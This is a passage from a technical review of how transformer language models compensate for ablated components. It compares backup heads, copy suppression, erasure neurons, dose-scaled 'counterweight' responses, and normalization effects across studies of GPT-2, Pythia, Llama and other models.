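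|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 1 independently | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B adds 1 only when A is absent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B each add 1, and a later component cancels any excess over 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B feed a later component, which adds 1 if it hears from either | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows plain redundancy, where removing A lowers the total by A's full contribution. The second row shows inhibition. GPT-2 Small's backup heads are closest to this case, because the name movers' output lowers the backups' attention to the correct name. In the third row, the total saturates at one head's contribution because a later component removes the excess.

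The fourth row is also a case of saturation, but its measured self-repair is zero. Neither head writes to the logit directly, so A has no direct effect, and both changes that the formula compares are zero. Removing A is still harmless, so a model can be highly redundant without showing any self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense.

The inhibition may be indirect. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads, while every other component still received it. If the retrieval heads inhibited the backups directly, this should have increased the backups' contribution. Instead, their average contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas it rose when the retrieval heads were ablated outright. The backups in that experiment seem to respond to changes that reach them through other components.

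### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such arrangements systematically. It describes a circuit as a set of gates, each made up of a receiving component and the components that send to it. An AND gate works only if every sender is present, an OR gate works if at least one is, and an ADDER gate sums the senders' contributions.

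Chen and colleagues used two opposite interventions to tell the gates apart. Noising starts from a run on the normal text and replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from an altered text. Denoising starts from a run on the altered text and restores the normal signal on one connection. If two senders are joined by OR, noising one connection changes nothing because the other is enough to keep the receiver on, but denoising one switches the receiver on. An AND gate gives the reverse pattern, and both interventions detect an ADDER gate. The team therefore classed a connection as OR if only denoising found it.

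In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, OR gates almost always received connections from heads of the same type, while AND gates usually combined different types. This is expected if heads of the same type can substitute for each other. Removing a single connection from an OR gate also had little effect on the output, but this is weak support because noising had already failed to detect those connections for the same reason.

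A better test is to delete the whole circuit from the model. On three tasks, deleting a circuit found with both interventions did more damage than deleting one of the same size found by noising alone, the usual search. Noising alone had evidently missed alternatives that still worked. Its circuits also varied more between runs, as expected if it kept an arbitrary member of each redundant group.

How much of a model is redundant in this way is less clear. One search method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another found far more ADDER ones. The classification also assumes that noising and denoising should each keep the same number of connections, because a longer list from either would make some ADDER connections look like AND or OR ones. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds, and components whose effects add up don't compensate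 for one another.

These OR gates also differ from backup heads. Removing a connection changes only what one receiver gets from one sender. The sender keeps running and other components still read its output, so any head it inhibits stays inhibited. The experiment can therefore find receivers that need only one of several signals, as in the fourth row of the table, but not heads that become more active when another is gone.

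### When joint damage exceeds the sum

If two sets of heads can substitute for each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Gong and colleagues tested this on the name movers and their backups. The table shows how far the logit difference fell from its value of 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads ablated | Separate losses added up | Loss when ablated together |
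|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together causes 1.9 times the total loss from ablating them separately, while the losses from random sets of the same size were roughly additive. The excess comes from the interaction between the two groups, since within each group the joint loss is slightly smaller than the sum. The ratio would be 1 if the heads were independent and below 1 if they all had to be present.

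A ratio above 1 rules out independence, but it can occur without a spare component. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit and a later component always cancels 0.7 of it. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3, and removing the canceller raises it by 0.7, so the separate losses add up to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Removing both lowers the logit by 0.3, which is a larger loss than that sum. Unlike removing a pure canceller, removing the backups from the intact model lowers the logit difference, so as a group they already support the right answer.

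Other parts of the model also contribute to the right answer. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model still scores the right name above the wrong one in 71% of prompts.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger ratio. Ye trained 4-layer models to sort short sequences of numbers and tested them on longer ones, then compared each component's gradient with the damage done by ablating it. The components whose gradients most overstated their importance were mainly heads in the second layer. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8, which Ye calls 14 times the damage that the individual results predict.

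That figure is not comparable with Gong and colleagues' 1.9, because it is the joint loss divided by the average of the separate losses, not their sum. Across ten models, Ye classed 35 heads as overstated, or 3.5 per model. If the joint ablation removed about that many components, the separate losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the ratio of the joint loss to that sum would be about 4. The models also varied widely. In one, the joint loss was only 14 points, less than twice the average separate loss of 9.

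Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right. Suppose the right token leads its rival by 1.5 logits and two independent heads each contribute 1 logit to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change, but removing both makes the answer wrong, even though the heads don't affect each other. Pruning studies that measure accuracy have the same problem. Gong and colleagues avoid it by measuring the logit difference. Ye attributes the excess joint loss to components that compensate for one another, but did not measure whether the surviving components changed.

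### More spares, less repair

Gupta and colleagues' figures for the Pythia models suggest that the supply of spare heads does not determine how well a model compensates. By their attention-based score, the 410-million-parameter model has 98 retrieval heads and the 12-billion-parameter model has 389. Both favour the right name by about 4.3 logits, but the smaller model recovered all of a loss of 0.5 logits, while the larger one recovered less than a quarter.

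The count may be too high, because it includes heads that attend from the repeated name back to its first occurrence, and these heads may not be able to copy the answer. Even so, the model with about four times as many candidates shows much less repair. In the larger model, more of the retrieval heads may add their contributions together, so that removing some of them loses nearly everything they contributed.

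## The case that compensation is suppression being lifted

A model can also compensate for a missing head without any spare heads. If a later component always cancels part of a head's output, removing the head leaves less to cancel. On this view, the later component follows the same fixed rule after an ablation, and only its input has changed.

Rushing and Nanda illustrate the idea with an early component that adds 1 to a logit and a later one that reads this output and subtracts 0.7. Zeroing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and measured self-repair is 0.7. They call this loss of erasure "anti-erasure". No other component has taken over the early component's job. Its net contribution to the logit was 0.3, and the ablation removes all of it.

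This works only if the later component reads the early one's output. If some third component caused both the addition and the subtraction, ablating the early component would leave the subtraction in place, and there would be no self-repair. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a model in which one head copies tokens and another slightly lowers the same tokens' logits. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head never receives the copying head's output and cannot respond to its ablation. So finding a component that writes against the answer is not enough to explain self-repair.

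### Copy suppression

The best-understood suppressing component is head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative heads in the indirect-object circuit. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary text and found that it mostly does one thing, which they call copy suppression. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
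2. Head 10.7 attends back to "love", because its query responds to that prediction.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

The second and third steps are visible in the weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the residual stream at the current position contained only the prediction of one token. In 95.7% of cases, it would attend most to that token.

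To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model:

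share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions.

The figure depends on the measure, and was 45% by the average absolute change in prediction loss. The test is fairly lenient, since parts of it recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads. In a stricter version, the head could use only the directions for predicted tokens to choose where to attend. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after the researchers included related words and fitted a correction for each token. The evidence is therefore stronger for what the head does than for what makes it attend.

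In the indirect-object task, ablating the name movers leaves the two negative heads little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues replaced only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, and both negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names. This confirmed that the name movers control where the negative heads attend. The 39% of self-repair that comes from the negative heads is therefore almost entirely copy suppression.

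Only the negative heads fit the simple arithmetic above, because the backup heads add more to the right answer instead of subtracting less. But the name mover heads already influence both groups in the intact model.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 has already lowered a token's logit, 11.10 has less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated 10.7, 11.10 received a stronger prediction and suppressed it more. They traced up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss to this route. A head that responds to the strength of a prediction, whichever component produced it, is more like a proportional regulator with a fixed reference than a mechanism for offsetting one particular head.

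Suppressing heads also appear in models other than GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, McDougall and colleagues' weight test identified two of the three heads that write most strongly against the right name, and they found weaker cases in Pythia models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the weights of Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL to score how strongly each head suppresses particular relations, including copied names. The scores correlated with what the heads wrote when the models ran. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found heads that suppress a repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and reports that suppression develops later in training than copying. These studies do not measure how much self-repair these heads cause in larger models.

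### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues found that MLP layers in Chinchilla erase part of what earlier layers write. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, just before the last MLP layer, and looked at the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its total effect would have hidden the erasure.

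A few neurons can do much of the repair on a given token. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the researchers ablated head 30.8 on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On over 40% of these tokens, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect. The top few neurons together often accounted for most of the layer's total repair.

Such sums can make the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed by small amounts, with increases and decreases largely cancelling. The sum of only the largest increases can therefore exceed the whole layer's repair.

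The neurons responsible also differ between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token in the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. They suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of related words. If so, which neurons have something to erase would depend on what the model is predicting. Some of the variation may also be due to chance, since they picked the largest changes separately for each token.

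The Llama-7B result supports anti-erasure less clearly than those from the smaller models. In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most had typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron had done so on average. The other leading neurons must have compensated in some way other than by reducing an earlier subtraction.

### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

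Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength of the signal in steps because a single ablation doesn't show whether a backup switched on or a suppressor weakened.

They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

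One or two neurons in each model, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those it has on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

The dose scale describes any value of a core neuron relative to its values on the two statements:

value = midpoint + dose × (normal value − partner's value) / 2

Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the value at 5, a dose of 0 sets it to 3, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1. At 0, the value no longer distinguishes true from false. At −1, it indicates the wrong answer as strongly as it normally indicates the right one.

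Measuring how a later component responds takes a second intervention. The researchers held the core at some dose and replaced the later component's value with its value on the partner statement, where they held the core at the same dose on the partner's own scale. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the component's contribution, which is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. The core is held at the same dose in both runs, so any loss this causes by itself cancels out.

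The table shows one neuron per model, adding its contributions on true and false statements.

| Model | Intact (dose +1) | Signal reversed (dose −1) | Far beyond reversal (dose −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −2.14 | 1.09 | 3.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.74 | −1.01 | 8.73 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.52 | 0.07 | 3.17 |

All four neurons move against the core throughout. They oppose the right answer in the intact model and support it at the most extreme dose, so they could look like backups to someone who saw only the last column. They support the right answer there because the core's signal has been reversed and now favours the wrong one. The large positive contributions in that column also come from core values far outside their natural range. Within that range, the Qwen neuron never supports the right answer and only opposes it less.

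### A fixed gain

Ahmad and colleagues found that a straight line describes these responses well between doses of +1 and −1:

*E* = own + gain × dose

*E* is the later component's contribution, "own" is the part of it that does not depend on the core, and the gain is how much *E* changes per unit of dose. Each component has one gain but separate "own" values for true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative gain counterweights and those with positive gain relays. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the later component would have an "own" value of 0 and a gain of −0.7.

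The Mistral neuron in the table has an "own" value of about −0.40 on true statements and a gain of about −0.40. The line therefore predicts a contribution of −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 with the core's signal removed and 0 with it reversed. The measured values were −0.77 in the intact model and 0.02 with the signal reversed. With the signal removed, the neuron still pushes against the right answer half as strongly as in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues could calculate the core's share of the intact model's contribution for 47 components, and the median was 39%.

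They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The table summarizes the results for all components after the core.

| Model | Components tested | Counterweights | Relays | Variance predicted at held-out doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
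| Total | 81 | 52 | 16 | |

Of the 81 components, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Seven of the other 13 had gains indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold.

The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about transformers in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights raise or lower recognizable words for truth or falsity, such as "true", "wrong" or "genuine". Components that don't raise or lower such words might respond differently. The experiments also cover only one task, with the answer read at a single position.

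The held-out test shows that the responses are smooth, but not that they are exactly linear. The new doses lay between the ones used for fitting, so any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, accounting for measurement noise, and a quadratic curve did better still. The curvature is real but small, and allowing for it barely changed the estimated gains. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the straight line no longer fits.

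A component that stayed at its normal level until the signal fell below some threshold would not fit this pattern, at least on average. But averaging over hundreds of prompts could hide thresholds that vary from prompt to prompt.

A straight line doesn't rule out regulation either, because a proportional regulator would also produce one. The behaviour of the intact model is better evidence for counterweights. The neurons in the first table lower the margin even in the intact model, which one would not expect of components that were there to protect the right answer. A regulator could do this only if it also pushed against the right answer by a constant amount.

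The pattern persisted under a different type of disturbance. Instead of swapping the core's value, Ahmad and colleagues trained a perturbation that shifted the outputs of attention and MLP layers at the final position. Of the 31 components they compared, 15 came to support the right verdict on both true and false statements under the swap, the perturbation and the two combined. They also found the same responses in the base models, before instruction tuning. In an audit of the final normalization, they attributed at most 4.5% of the change to that step.

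In the three models with two core neurons, later components responded more to dosing both neurons than to dosing either alone. At low doses in Mistral, the joint response exceeded the sum of the separate ones. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the part of the signal that one core neuron still carries when only the other is dosed. A counterweight can therefore respond to a signal spread over several components rather than to a single partner.

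### Gains and weights

If the gain is a property of the trained network and not just a product of the experiment, there should be some evidence of it in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction each core neuron writes with the directions each later component reads, and scored the alignment relative to 2,000 random neurons or attention channels in the same layer. Components with higher alignment tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Qwen and Gemma.

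The alignment score has no sign, so it can show that a component depends strongly on the core, but not whether the component will compensate for the core's loss or worsen the damage. It also misses influences that act by changing where a head attends. And it correlates about as well with a component's contribution in the intact model as with the gain, as expected, since the gain is part of that contribution. Leaving the intact run out of the fit lowered the correlations only to between 0.43 and 0.83, but the researchers do not claim that the weights reveal the gain separately.

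### Where standard ablations fall on the scale

On the dose scale, a standard ablation is just another replacement value:

dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (½ × (normal value − partner's value))

The neuron has a value of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 3) / 2 = −1.5, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement, it gives a dose of (0 − 3) / −2 = +1.5, which strengthens the signal. Zero ablation would remove the signal only if the midpoint were zero.

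Mean ablation does better on average. If the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements and its mean is 3, the dose for this pair is 0. But a second pair might have values of 3.7 and 3.3, with a midpoint of 3.5. Replacing 3.7 with 3 then gives a dose of −2.5. When the values within a pair are close together, a modest change in value can produce a large dose. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value.

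With resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement value. In this task, a value from another statement of the same kind gives a dose near +1 and removes almost none of the signal, while a value from a statement of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. The contribution of a counterweight with a gain of −0.7 would rise by 0 in the first case and by 1.4 in the second. Self-repair would look erratic to a researcher, even though the component followed the same rule both times.

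The scale is harder to apply to ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found self-repair to be very noisy. One number describes how much signal remains for every later component when there are two possible answers, but with more answers that amount can differ between components, depending on which part of the signal each reads. Ordinary text also usually has no natural partner prompt to define the scale.

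### Counterweights in the indirect-object circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the heads. They paired sentences that differed only in which name was the recipient, and changed the dose of name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 together. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough in the model to respond.

| Head | Type of head | Gain | Follows the law? |
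|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | labelled backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative | −0.035 | no |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 as a backup, although it was not among the eight that Wang and colleagues originally listed. The third name mover, 10.0, also contributes more as the signal from the other two weakens.

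"Counterweight" here covers heads that support the right name as well as heads that oppose it. Head 10.7 lowers the right name's logit, but lowers it less when the name movers' signal weakens. A backup head that supports the right name can also have a negative gain, as long as its support is stronger when the signal is weak. Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as becoming important once the name movers are gone. A negative gain is compatible with that description, but it implies that the name movers were already influencing the backup heads before the ablation.

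Head 10.7 accounts for about 70% of the sum of the seven gains, while McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of self-repair to the two negative heads combined. These figures are not directly comparable, because McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and added up changes in direct effects, whereas Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal and measured each head's total effect. By either measure, suppression is a major part of the response in this circuit.

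Three heads did not follow the law. Two of them, the backups 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response to the signal. The third, 11.10, had a curved response, which Ahmad and colleagues traced to 10.7. Head 11.10 receives much of the name movers' signal through 10.7, whose own response partly hides the effect. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly straight, and its gain strengthened from −0.07 to −0.27. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, compensate for each other.

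The weights also support McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers act through later heads' queries. Across the ten heads, the gain correlated at 0.82 with how well the name movers' output matched a head's query weights. For the key and value weights, the correlations were about −0.25.

With only ten heads, the exact results depend on the analysis. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the intact run, two of the heads no longer had reliable gains, and one head that comes too early to respond appeared to have a reliable gain. With a different choice of reference values, all ten heads had reliable gains, but the predictions at held-out doses were less accurate. The experiments also don't rule out components that have almost no connection to the signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say that finding such a component would show their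 account fails in that setting.

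## The case that normalization and the ablation itself produce it

A logit can partly recover after an ablation even if every later head and neuron produces the same output as before. Ablation usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization scales up what remains.

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head, held every later component at its intact output and let only the final LayerNorm respond to the ablation. This still recovered a significant part of the logit, although they had expected attention heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair.

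### How LayerNorm compensates

Let *S* be the final scale factor in the intact run and *S*′ the scale factor after the ablation. If no later head or MLP responds, then

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

The first term is the enlargement of the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, also slightly enlarged. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, ablation removes the head's direct effect of 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Measured self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the direct effect removed.

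The 0.30 depends on the size of the logit, not on the head's direct effect. If the direct effect had been only 0.2, the first term would still be 0.30, and removing the head would raise the logit by about 0.1. If the token's logit had been 2, the first term would be just 0.04. A token whose logit is below average moves further down. Because the factor is the same for every token, rescaling makes the output distribution sharper without changing the order of the tokens.

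Subtracting the average logit doesn't remove this effect, because rescaling also widens the gaps between tokens. With a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 logits grows by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda consider this nontrivial, since in many models a direct effect above 1 is large for a head.

Simple geometry explains why the stream usually shrinks. If *c* is the head's output and *h* is the rest of the stream, the squared size of the whole is

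|*h* + *c*|² = |*h*|² + 2*h* · *c* + |*c*|²

Zero ablation removes the head's output *c* and leaves only the rest of the residual stream, *h*, with squared norm |*h*|². This shrinks the stream unless *c* points clearly against *h*, because even an output orthogonal to *h* adds |*c*|² to the squared norm. Resample ablation replaces *c* with another output, which adds a similar amount back, so the stream shrinks mainly when the original output was better aligned with *h* than the replacement is. Rushing and Nanda expect this on tokens where the head's direct effect is large, because other components are probably predicting the same token.

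### Heads with only LayerNorm after them

The clearest evidence comes from the last layer of the Pythia models, where only the final normalization can change in response to an ablated head. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well, and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio *S*/*S*′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This order is expected from the geometry, since resample ablation restores the most length and zero ablation restores none.

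For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation often raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. Zeroing a head in this layer can shrink the residual stream by around 5%, and normalization then scales up what remains. If the logit is 15, this rescaling adds about 0.75, which outweighs any smaller direct effect. The choice of ablation doesn't always matter this much. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, all three types changed the scale by similar amounts.

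### How much of the repair is rescaling

When the ablated head is in an earlier layer, later heads and MLPs can also respond, so Rushing and Nanda had to separate their contribution from LayerNorm's. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, measured at the original normalization scale, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization. In many layers of most models, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

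They describe the figure as directional rather than precise. Before averaging, they clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which can distort the average. Suppose rescaling restored 60% of the direct effect on half the tokens and deepened the loss by 60% of the direct effect on the other half. The true average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 30%. They note that the figure could partly reflect 30% of tokens on which the repair from LayerNorm exceeds the head's whole direct effect.

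The paper also sometimes calls the figure a share of self-repair, but it is calculated as a share of the head's direct effect. For example, if later changes restored 60% of the direct effect in total, and LayerNorm restored 30% of the direct effect, LayerNorm would account for half of the self-repair.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the effect of the final normalization directly rather than as a remainder. They subtracted each GPT-2 Small head's output from the final residual stream, so no other component's output could change, and calculated the effect on the correct token's logit with the normalization scale fixed and with it recomputed. The two results differed on average by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect. This average ignores signs, so it includes cases where rescaling makes the loss worse and isn't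 the share of the loss that LayerNorm repairs. Their formula also doesn't subtract the average logit, so part of the difference could be a shift common to all tokens.

The same researchers produced versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm by replacing each changing scale factor with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning the model between replacements. The resulting models predict text almost as well as ordinary ones, and the 49% discrepancy falls to exactly zero. Repeating the name-mover ablation in such a model would show how much self-repair occurs without normalization.

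Rescaling can explain very little of the self-repair on the indirect-object task. Gong and colleagues measured a logit difference of 2.57, of which the three name movers contributed 2.52. If every other component had kept its original output, removing the name movers would have left 0.05, and normalization would have had to multiply that by about 46 to reach the observed 2.29. The 0.05 is imprecise because it is a small difference between two uncertain averages, but even if it were really 0.3, the residual stream would have had to shrink to about an eighth of its size.

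Gong and colleagues also tested normalization directly by fixing the scale factor of every LayerNorm at its value in the intact model. This is a stricter control than fixing only the last one, because every head and MLP receives the residual stream through its own normalization. An ablation can therefore change what a later head outputs just by changing the scale of its input. Under Rushing and Nanda's method, that change would count as the head's response.

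Fixing all the scales reduced the growth in the backup heads' ablation effect from 0.076 to 0.062, so 81% of it remained. The average growth for the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had therefore inflated the measured effects of heads in general and made the backups harder to pick out, which is why fixing the scales raised the AUC of conditional co-ablation from 0.941 to 0.983. Also fixing the average that LayerNorm subtracts gave an AUC of 0.978.

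Ahmad and colleagues reached the lowest estimate. They measured the final scale in three of their four models, using 50 pairs of true and false statements for each. If only the scale had changed, each later neuron's contribution to the verdict would have been multiplied by *S*/*S*′. A positive multiplier can't turn a neuron that opposes the right answer into one that supports it, yet the neurons they featured made that change. They calculated that in half of the 12 cases, the multiplier alone would have moved the neuron's contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change. In the others, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change.

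| Study | What the researchers disturbed | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Single heads, by resample ablation | Logit restored by rescaling, as a share of the head's direct effect | about 30% |
| Baroni and colleagues | Single heads, by subtraction from the final stream | Average error from ignoring rescaling, as a share of the average effect | 49% |
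| Gong and colleagues | Three name movers, by zero ablation | Backups' growth that disappears when all scales are fixed | 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two neurons, by swapping in other values | Change in a later neuron's contribution that rescaling explains | at most 4.5% |

Most of the disagreement arises because the two studies multiplied different quantities by the ratio. Rushing and Nanda counted the gain in the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues counted the gain in one neuron's contribution. At a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.30, but a contribution of 0.5 gains only 0.01. Ahmad and colleagues would therefore have found a small share even if the residual stream had shrunk as much as it did in Rushing and Nanda's study.

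The stream often did not shrink. Deleting an output removes length from the stream, but Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced a neuron's value with its value on the partner statement, or with an even more extreme one. The replacement can add as much length as the original did, or more. At the most extreme dose in Qwen, the stream on true statements grew so much that the ratio fell to 0.89, and normalization shrank every logit. Ahmad and colleagues accept that LayerNorm contributes to self-repair when researchers delete a component, and they say their audit does not apply to that case.

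The importance of normalization thus depends on what a study measures. Normalization explains all the repair of last-layer heads in Pythia and can explain a good part of the repair on ordinary text, where researchers track a single high logit. It matters much less for the indirect-object task, where the score is a small difference between two logits.

### Redistribution inside an attention head

Attention has its own normalization step, a function called softmax, which turns a head's attention scores into weights that sum to one. Lowering one token's score therefore raises the weights of the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that this can hide the importance of a score, and they call the effect attention self-repair.

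In their example, a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens have values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first token's score moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second token's score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0.

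Methods based on gradients miss these scores too. If *s* is a token's attention weight and *g* is how strongly the model's output depends on that weight, the gradient for the score of token *j* is

*s*ⱼ × sum over other tokens *k* of *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

When all the tokens that receive appreciable weight are equally useful, the differences in brackets are zero for those tokens, and the gradient is close to zero.

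Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds that they chose only to obtain a set of examples. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the two largest scores together did more damage than the combined damage from removing each alone. This result confirms the mechanism but gives little evidence of how common it is, because they had selected cases in which the tokens were nearly interchangeable.

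The effect also differs from what backup heads do. A backup head changes what it writes, whereas here a head shifts its attention between tokens and its output stays nearly the same. This could still compensate for the loss of an earlier head. Suppose a name occurs twice and an earlier head helps a later one attend to the first occurrence. If a researcher ablates the earlier head, the later one may attend to the second occurrence and copy the same name. Since the earlier head had no direct effect on the logits, Rushing and Nanda's formula would show no self-repair.

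Edin and colleagues' tests suggest that LayerNorm distorts estimates of importance more than softmax does, at least in some models. Their method for rating the importance of input words corrects for both. They scored the method by how much the prediction suffered when they removed the words it rated highest. In Llama-3.2-1B, leaving out the softmax correction lowered the score by at most 0.04 on each of six datasets. Leaving out the LayerNorm correction lowered the score on all six, in one case from 0.69 to 0.36. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, the method scored higher without the LayerNorm correction on five of the six.

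### Internal states that no text produces

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce, and normalization is one example of this wider problem. Rushing and Nanda think many observed cases of self-repair could be uninteresting consequences of this problem.

Even realistic replacement values can create unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the set of natural states could have, swapping single coordinates between those states will eventually produce an unnatural one. Suppose all natural states lie on a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not. Resample ablation has the same weakness, since the replacement output may never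 naturally occur alongside the other heads' outputs on this text.

An unnatural state might even activate a route through the model that plays no part in its normal behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention on part of a model's internal state can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. The paper also cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that estimates from replacing activations include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the replacement. A large ablation is therefore more likely to mislead than a small one.

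The known backup heads do not look like an artefact of this kind. Gong and colleagues repeated conditional co-ablation with four types of replacement, and the AUC was 0.941 with zeros, 0.974 with averages, 0.961 with resampled outputs and 0.963 with random values of a similar size and spread. Much the same heads therefore stand out each time, though they may repair different amounts. These heads also respond to small reductions in the name movers' output and sometimes move names without any ablation. An artefact is harder to rule out on ordinary text, where researchers have not identified the responding heads in as much detail.

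### Reducing the side effects

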